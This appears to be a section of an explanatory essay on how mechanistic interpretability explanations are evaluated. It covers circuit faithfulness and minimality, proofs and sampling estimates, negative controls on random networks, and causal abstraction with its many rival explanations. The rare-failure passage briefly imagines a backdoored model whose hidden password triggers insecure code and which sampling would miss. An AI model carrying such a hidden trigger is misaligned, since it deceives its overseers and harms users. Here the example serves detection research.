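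Researchers could get some evidence on whether explanations must grow as fast as models by explaining models of several sizes equally accurately and measuring how long the explanations had to be. If the length grew as fast as the number of weights, despite years of better methods, optimism about explaining large models would look much less plausible. Across Gemma 3 models, the number of neurons needed per token grew about 20-fold while the number of weights grew 100-fold. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many words it would take to explain those neurons.

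Teaching experiments could also help identify alien concepts. Schut's group taught grandmasters only those AlphaZero concepts that a machine student had learned. A harder test would use concepts that clearly influence AlphaZero's moves but that the machine student failed to learn. Any that grandmasters also couldn't learn, whatever the teaching method, would be good candidates.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

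Researchers who propose a circuit usually judge it by narrower standards. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines three. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task, complete if it includes every part the model uses for the task, and minimal if it is as small as it can be while staying faithful.

These requirements can conflict when a model has backups. Suppose a model scores the right verb form 4 points higher than the wrong one, and part A supplies all 4 points. Part B is a backup that supplies 4 points only if A is missing. Part C has nothing to do with the task.

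| Proposed circuit | Score of the circuit | Circuit without A | Full model without A | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes | No |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and C | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, but someone who relied on it would expect the model to fail without A. The usual test of completeness catches this by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model. If F is the score, C the circuit and M the model, then

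|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set K of parts in the circuit. When the circuit is A and K is also A, the difference is 4.

Whether the circuit of A and B is minimal depends on how minimality is defined. Removing B alone doesn't change the score, so B looks unnecessary. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition allows other parts to be removed first. Once A is gone, removing B takes the score from 4 to 0, so B belongs in the circuit. C is excluded because removing it never changes the score.

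*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimality. One requires only that removing any single part makes the circuit unfaithful. Such a circuit can still contain surplus parts. For example, if one part adds 2 points to the score and another subtracts 2, removing either changes the score, but removing both does not. The strictest kind, cardinal minimality, requires the smallest faithful circuit. In the example with the backup, that circuit has a single part, so a researcher who insisted on it would always leave out either A or its backup.

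A circuit's faithfulness also depends on how researchers test it. They often keep every outgoing connection of the parts they selected, including ones their method didn't identify. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that this can make a circuit look better than it is, and that keeping only the identified connections is a stricter test. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits from four automated methods and found that the worse of two circuits sometimes scored higher on faithfulness, even when both were the same size and came from the same method. How often this happened depended on the intervention used in the test.

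Researchers also commonly remove the circuit and test what is left of the model. In the example, removing A leaves a score of 4, which reveals a backup. *Query Circuits* (2025) ran this test on circuits behind individual multiple-choice answers, and the remaining parts of the model had low, near-random scores. Those scores don't establish that the circuits contained everything important, because the remainders did badly whichever method had found the circuit, even though the circuits varied in quality. A model with many parts missing may fail just because it is badly damaged, so this test is better at exposing a bad circuit than at confirming a good one.

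### Proofs and estimates

All these tests use a sample of inputs, so a circuit could pass them and still fail on an untested input. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proposed scoring an explanation by the proof it makes possible. The proof has to guarantee that the model reaches a minimum accuracy over all the inputs of interest. A good explanation should allow a proof that is short, meaning a computer can check it quickly, and tight, meaning the guaranteed accuracy is close to the real one.

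Suppose a small model reads ten numbers from 0 to 99 and has to name the largest. Running it on all 10^20 possible lists would give its exact accuracy but take far too long. This brute-force proof consists of the computational trace repeated for every input.

Suppose somebody explains that an attention head attends to the larger of any two numbers. A proof based on this could check the 4,950 possible pairs instead of all the lists. The proof would have to assume the worst about anything left unchecked, so it might guarantee only 95% accuracy for a model that is right 99.9% of the time. A better explanation would allow a higher guarantee without a longer proof. If the explanation were wrong, the pairs would fail the check and the proof would guarantee little or nothing.

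Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that more faithful explanations led to shorter proofs and tighter bounds. They rate this approach, which Jaburi has worked on, above autoencoders and ordinary circuit analysis. A proof measures both accuracy and a kind of simplicity, and a plausible explanation that doesn't match the model doesn't improve the proof. But a proof doesn't measure whether a person understands the explanation, since a computer can check a proof that no human can follow.

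The main obstacle is size. In 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, where superposition adds noise. Suppose 1,000 unexplained terms can each change a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them changing the score in the same direction, for a total of 10. If their signs were random and independent, the total would typically be only about 0.3. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* pursues narrower guarantees about the circuits that automated methods find.

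The Alignment Research Center asks for an estimate of a model's behaviour instead of a proof. An explanation should make that estimate at least as accurate as one from sampling, which means running the model on randomly chosen inputs, with the same amount of computation. If a model fails on 10% of inputs, a sample of 10,000 gives an estimate that is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points. An explanation that used as much computation and led to an estimate of 14% would be off by 4 points, so it would not meet the standard even if it sounded convincing.

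This standard is most interesting for rare failures. Suppose the password that makes a model write insecure code appears in one input in a million. A sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 99% chance of containing no failures, so sampling would suggest that the model is safe. An explanation that included the password neuron could give roughly the right failure rate. An explanation that missed the neuron would do no worse than a sample of 10,000, but it would do worse than a sample of ten million, which would contain about ten failures. So the standard becomes stricter as the sampling budget grows.

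For a large model, an estimate should be easier to obtain than a proof because it doesn't have to assume the worst about every unexplained term. But it can be wrong without warning, for example if terms that seemed independent turn out to have effects in the same direction on certain inputs. Hilton's 0.01% estimate suggests that researchers are far from meeting the standard for the best models.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

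A method can also score well on a network with nothing to explain. Researchers check for this with negative controls, such as untrained networks.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the open Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and a judge used each description to decide whether highlighted tokens really activated that feature.

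In the larger models, descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. A random network starts with the same numbers every time the word "tornado" appears, so an autoencoder can pick out the resulting pattern. The description "the word tornado" will then be correct, even though the network has learned nothing about tornadoes. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model new random numbers for every occurrence of every token, the scores fell to nearly chance.

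But the features in the trained and random networks differed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we might expect of abstract concepts. In the random networks, features in later layers mostly still responded to only one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a good average description score isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

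Some evidence supports the researchers who develop autoencoders. In 2023 a team at Anthropic found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and in Heap's smallest models the random versions also scored relatively low. They can also cite interventions such as the Texas swap, because a random network has no sensible answers to change.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this defence. They trained autoencoders on real language models but fixed some of the autoencoders' parts at random values. In one version, called soft-frozen, each feature's direction could move only a limited distance from its random starting point. This version scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, such as which country Paris is in, compared with 0.72 for normal autoencoders. The descriptions of its features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders.

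The soft-frozen directions could still learn a lot, which makes this result less damning than it sounds. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the study, has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A feature whose direction started out unrelated to a concept could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with that concept's direction. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6, which is still surprisingly high for random directions but shows that training adds something.

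### The dead salmon argument

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. A scan measures activity at thousands of points, and the analysis didn't correct for testing so many. A test with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand will produce about ten false alarms across 10,000 points.

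*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem, which affects probes, circuits and other methods as well as autoencoders. In one demonstration, a probe on a language model with random weights could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The network had learned nothing about films, but its activations still carried information about which words were in the review. Correcting for the number of tests, as neuroscientists learned to do, doesn't fix this, because the probe really does perform better than chance, even though its performance isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

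The paper therefore recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a comparison against networks that lack the supposed mechanism. This needn't take much computation. A trained network would outscore all of 20 random ones by luck only 1 time in 21, or just under 5%. The paper also answers the objection that the field simply needs better methods by pointing out that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on how complex a probe can be, are themselves statistical remedies, introduced one method at a time. The recommendation doesn't apply to exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses and doesn't claim to have tested them.

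These findings also weaken an argument that Ayonrinde and Jaburi make for believing explanations that pass their tests. They say that if an explanation correctly predicts a model's activations at every layer, it would be close to a miracle if it were false. The argument is good when false explanations would usually fail the same tests. But the random networks show that some popular tests are easy to pass, so researchers need to find out how often empty explanations pass before they treat passing as strong evidence.

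### Controls in use

Researchers now use several negative controls, which rule out different mistakes.

| Control | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | Did training produce the result? |
| A network trained on a different task | Is the result specific to this task? |
| A network with one block of layers made random | Does the result depend on those layers? |
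| Shuffled labels | Would the method find something in meaningless labels? |
| A random direction that resembles real activations | Would any typical change have the same effect? |

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses shuffled labels and random directions as controls to study directions that are supposed to encode which answer a cue in the prompt pointed to. The controls go through the same procedure as the real labels and directions, so any effect they produce must come from the procedure.

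A badly chosen control can be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies autoencoders to networks that solve equations from physics. One control shuffles the values of a physical quantity across points in space and time. Shuffling destroys the quantity's smoothness, and even an untrained network computes smooth functions, so every quantity in the study passed this test easily. The study therefore compares each trained network with five untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations, and counts a result only if it beats 95% of the results from those networks.

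A method that rejects every empty case can still be wrong about the features it accepts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled autoencoder features in Pythia models by the next token they were most associated with. The labelling test rejected all 16 empty features it was given, including random directions. The researchers then removed real features with very strong associations to see whether this harmed the model's predictions of the associated token more than its other predictions. It did for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of matched control features. The labels were clearly informative, but more than half of those tested this way had no support from the removals.

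Some of the unsupported labels may still be right, since another part of the model could have taken over from the ablated one, or the effect could have been too small to detect. To find out how often an ablation misses a real effect, researchers need positive controls, which are cases where they already know what the method should find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes one source of these, a tool called Tracr that provides artificial transformers with known circuits.

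## Whether one model can have several correct explanations

Competing explanations of a model can pass the same strict tests. Suppose one researcher concludes from a test that a network adds three numbers by starting with the first two, and another concludes from the same test that it starts with the last two. At most one of them seems to be right, but we can't tell which from the test. Researchers have found that a great many competing explanations can pass some of the most widely used tests in mechanistic interpretability.

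### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple algorithm is a correct high-level description of a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer it as a foundation for the whole field. A researcher starts with an algorithm that a person can follow and lists its variables. A map then assigns each variable to a part of the network, and specifies which activations there stand for which values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. If i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, then

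τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

must hold for every change i that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

A variable can correspond to a group of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example in which two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Inputs of 3 and 5 give 0 and 2, while inputs of 4 and 4 give 0 and 0. Under the map, the pair means "equal" when the two neurons match and "different" when they don't. The map ignores how far apart the inputs are because the algorithm doesn't use that information.

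Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum S, keeps the third separate, and then adds it to S. The researcher suspects that a hidden neuron called L3 holds S.

To check, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which is patching where the algorithm predicts the result. On the input [1, 3, 5], the algorithm computes S = 4 and outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6], it computes S = 9 and outputs 15. If the researcher reruns it on [1, 3, 5] with S set to the 9 from the other run, it outputs 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then copies the network's L3 activation from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5]. If the network outputs 14, this is evidence that L3 holds S.

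Other hypotheses about L3 predict different answers.

| What L3 might hold | Value copied from [4, 5, 6] | Left over from [1, 3, 5] | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First + second | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| First + third | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Second + third | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| All three | 15 | Nothing | 15 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares these hypotheses, using input numbers from 1 to 10, at each layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

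Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score below 100%, because it may use a different method from the algorithm's.

### A sum that the network never computes

A network may spread a variable over several neurons, so researchers often have to search for it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, a method that learns a rotation of the activations into new coordinates. The researcher then replaces one coordinate's value with its value from another run and rotates the result back.

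Rotation makes the test easier to pass. Consider a network with three hidden neurons that copy the three inputs, and an output neuron that adds all three at once. It never computes the sum of two numbers, but we can choose a coordinate that mixes the first two neurons equally. Suppose the three neurons hold 1, 3 and 5 in one run, and the first two hold 4 and 5 in a second run, so their total is 5 higher. Copying the coordinate from the second run into the first raises each of these two neurons by 2.5, to 3.5 and 5.5. The network then outputs 3.5 + 5.5 + 5 = 14, as it would if it had stored the sum of the first two numbers and we had copied that sum instead.

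If we mix the second and third neurons instead, the output is 12, as it would be if the network had stored the sum of the last two numbers. Both results hold for every pair of inputs, so both algorithms score 100%.

In a sense, both descriptions are correct. The network's answer depends on the first two numbers only through their sum, and the same is true of the last two. The descriptions conflict only if we take them to say which sum the network computes first, and it computes neither. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is represented.

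### When the map can be anything

A rotation is a fairly simple map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any map, however complicated, that never merges two different sets of activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given a few assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and each layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The inputs must be countable, as texts are, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

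The proof first deals with activations that occur on ordinary inputs. Since every input produces different activations, the map can convert them to new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the input. The input determines the value of every variable in the algorithm, so each variable can be read from a single coordinate, whatever the network does with it.

The proof then deals with interventions. Copying a coordinate from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map has to convert this combination back into activations, and nothing about the network determines which ones. We can therefore choose activations that make the network output 14, as the algorithm requires. If we prefer the algorithm that starts with the last two numbers, we can choose activations that make the network output 12. There are always enough activations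 to choose from, because the combinations are countable and the available activations are not.

A map like this is a lookup table. It computes the algorithm's answer and then finds activations that make the network output that answer, regardless of how the network itself adds.

Philosophers had met a similar problem long before. An early view, which Geiger, Harding and Icard trace to Hilary Putnam, was that a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states. A series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this was too easy to satisfy. The theorem shows that requiring the system to match the computation under interventions, which seems much stricter, is still not strict enough if every map is allowed. This holds at least for interventions that copy values from other inputs, the kind researchers normally use.

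Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on the Pythia language models. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The maps were neural networks with up to eight layers.

For models with random weights, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100%. An untrained model has no method for choosing between Juana and Kristi, so the map must have learned to do the task. The largest model they tested, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. They also matched the algorithm to two smaller models that never learned the task.

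The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. In another experiment, on small networks that compared pairs of inputs, one of the algorithms never scored much above 50%, apparently because the map was too small. The language-model maps also had low accuracy on names that weren't in their training data.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

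Rival explanations can arise even without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if two binary inputs differ and 0 if they match.

The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid sets of labels on average, which makes roughly 45,500 explanations in total.

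One neuron can have several labels. Suppose a neuron has the invented activations in this table. To treat it as a logic gate, we have to choose a threshold above which its activation counts as 1.

| Inputs | Activation | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.45 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lowest threshold, copies the first input with the middle one, and computes AND with the highest. The labels of later neurons have to fit whichever threshold we choose, but often more than one choice works.

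Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. For example, "one or the other, but not both" uses different intermediate steps from "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

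Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm.

Many of the 85 circuits are probably near-duplicates, because a circuit that computes XOR will usually still do so with a useless connection added. The circuit test also shows only that part of a network can compute XOR by itself, not that the network relies on that part. But the search that began with algorithms did require agreement under interventions, and it still found 159 matches.

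It isn't clear how far this applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after about four gates. This is mildly encouraging, since language models use the same weights for a huge number of tasks. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

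*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests pretrained language models from three families. For each question, it takes the group of neurons that a researcher would report as responsible for the answer and tries every subset. Alternative explanations were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. So the problem occurs in real models, but it may be milder for their most confident answers.

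### Allowing only linear maps

Most researchers who use causal abstraction already restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions, which rules out the lookup table. This restriction makes sense because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily use a variable that a linear map can find. An eight-layer map, however, can find variables that the model might need many more layers to extract.

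The Pythia experiments fit this reasoning. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that models store information linearly, but that they can't justify the inference formally.

A search restricted to linear representations could also miss a variable that a network uses. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences, can store sequences non-linearly. Researchers cannot find out whether a model stores information linearly by using a method that assumes it does. An older debate about how complex a probe should be ran into the same difficulty, and nobody settled it.

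Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also find things that aren't there. They imagine a language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

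Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the value along the number direction is −1 for a singular subject and positive for a plural one. As (gender, number) pairs, "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1), and the model continues both with "is". Another coordinate mixes the two values equally. If we copy that coordinate from the second sentence into the first, both values increase by 3, which gives (0, 2). The number value is now positive, so the model writes "are".

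The intervention read the person's gender from a neuron that does nothing and wrote it into a direction that controls the verb. Someone who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They found examples in real language models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

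In the imaginary model, changing only the gender neuron would have no effect, which would expose the mistake. This test is harder in a real model, where few directions are completely inactive and it isn't obvious what it means for two of them to be unrelated. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore helps rule out false matches, but it doesn't guarantee that a match is genuine.

### Preferring simple explanations that generalise

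We could also prefer the simplest explanation. This gives us a good reason to reject the lookup table if we count the map as part of the explanation, because an eight-layer map with its own trained weights is a very long description of an untrained model that can't do the task.

Simplicity is less helpful with XOR. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the circuits with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation. They also ask why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node. Training doesn't usually reward a network for using as few neurons as possible, so a circuit's small size isn't evidence that the network uses it.

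Requiring an explanation to work on new inputs is easier to justify, because we want explanations in large part to predict what a model will do in new cases. This requirement also rules out the maps that failed on unfamiliar names, but it sometimes leaves more than one explanation. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are no new ones to try. The network that copies three numbers matches both of its algorithms on every input, so more testing can't rule out either one.

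Success on a sample of inputs also doesn't guarantee success on the rest. The forum discussion *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* includes an argument that if an algorithm matches a network on inputs 1 to n, we can always construct another network that behaves identically on those inputs but doesn't match the algorithm on input n + 1. For example, an explanation could leave out the password that triggers insecure code and still work on every ordinary prompt.

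Stronger assumptions can leave only one explanation. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can identify a causal abstraction if the system has a suitably simple structure, in which many low-level parts do similar jobs. The proof applies to a language model only if the model has that structure, which researchers would have to check. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims should state their assumptions. Those who use patching, for instance, usually assume that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel circuit.

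Researchers can also choose the map before training. Stanford AI Lab describes a method that trains a network to give the right answers after interchange interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. In the addition example, training would push L3 to serve as S. Researchers wouldn't have to search for a map afterwards, which removes much of the opportunity to find a false match. The method doesn't help with a model that researchers can't retrain.

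### Living with several explanations

Perhaps a model can have several correct explanations. Often these don't conflict, because they answer different questions or describe the model in different amounts of detail. For example, an explanation of the Dallas prompt in terms of cities and states is compatible with one in terms of neurons. Méloux and colleagues looked for harder cases, in which two explanations have the same purpose and level of detail but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the model.

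Even then, having a single explanation may matter less than having a useful one. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that distributed alignment search can produce an illusion by activating normally dormant pathways. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the model. That reply is reasonable if the goal is control, but it is a poor one for someone investigating an incident, who needs to know which pathway the model used when nobody was intervening.

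Scientists in other fields also find that their evidence fits more than one theory. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Interpretability researchers have one advantage over physicists, whose rival theories may differ about things nobody can observe. Researchers who disagree about a network's algorithm can still agree on every weight and activation.

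In other ways, interpretability researchers are worse off than physicists. Physicists often struggle to find even one theory that fits the data, and they know how to translate between the two versions of mechanics. A computer search found about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, and nobody has shown that they are all the same explanation in different words. Scientists with two rival theories can usually hope that a new observation will decide between them, but XOR has no inputs left to observe.

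Further interventions can still rule out some rival explanations. If a network had replaced the first two numbers with their sum, nobody could recover the first number from that layer. In the network that copies its inputs, anyone can read the first number from the first hidden neuron, so the network hasn't combined the two yet. Looking for information that an algorithm would have discarded is a useful additional test. The test is weaker in a transformer, because the residual stream can carry an old value forward long after the model has used it.

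### Saying that a model follows an algorithm

These results mean that claims about a model's algorithm need to be more specific, not that they are meaningless. A researcher who claims that a network adds the first two numbers first should also report which inputs they tested, what kind of map they allowed and which interventions they made. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes causal abstraction as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a valid interpretation. High interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore a reason to keep considering an explanation, but we need further evidence to prefer it to its rivals.

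Some earlier results are less open to competing explanations than others. Nanda's group found the circle method in their network's weights, without training a flexible map between the network and the method, so it would be hard to fit a very different algorithm to the same evidence. The Texas swap in Claude supports the narrower claim that the model has an intermediate step for the state. It doesn't show that the two-step route is the whole algorithm.

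If all the surviving explanations of a model agree on a point, researchers can state it without choosing between them. If the explanations disagree about what the model would do with an unusual input, researchers can test the model on it. But two explanations might agree about every input and intervention that either covers. There may then be no answer to which one the model really follows, just as there is no answer to which two numbers the copying network adds first.
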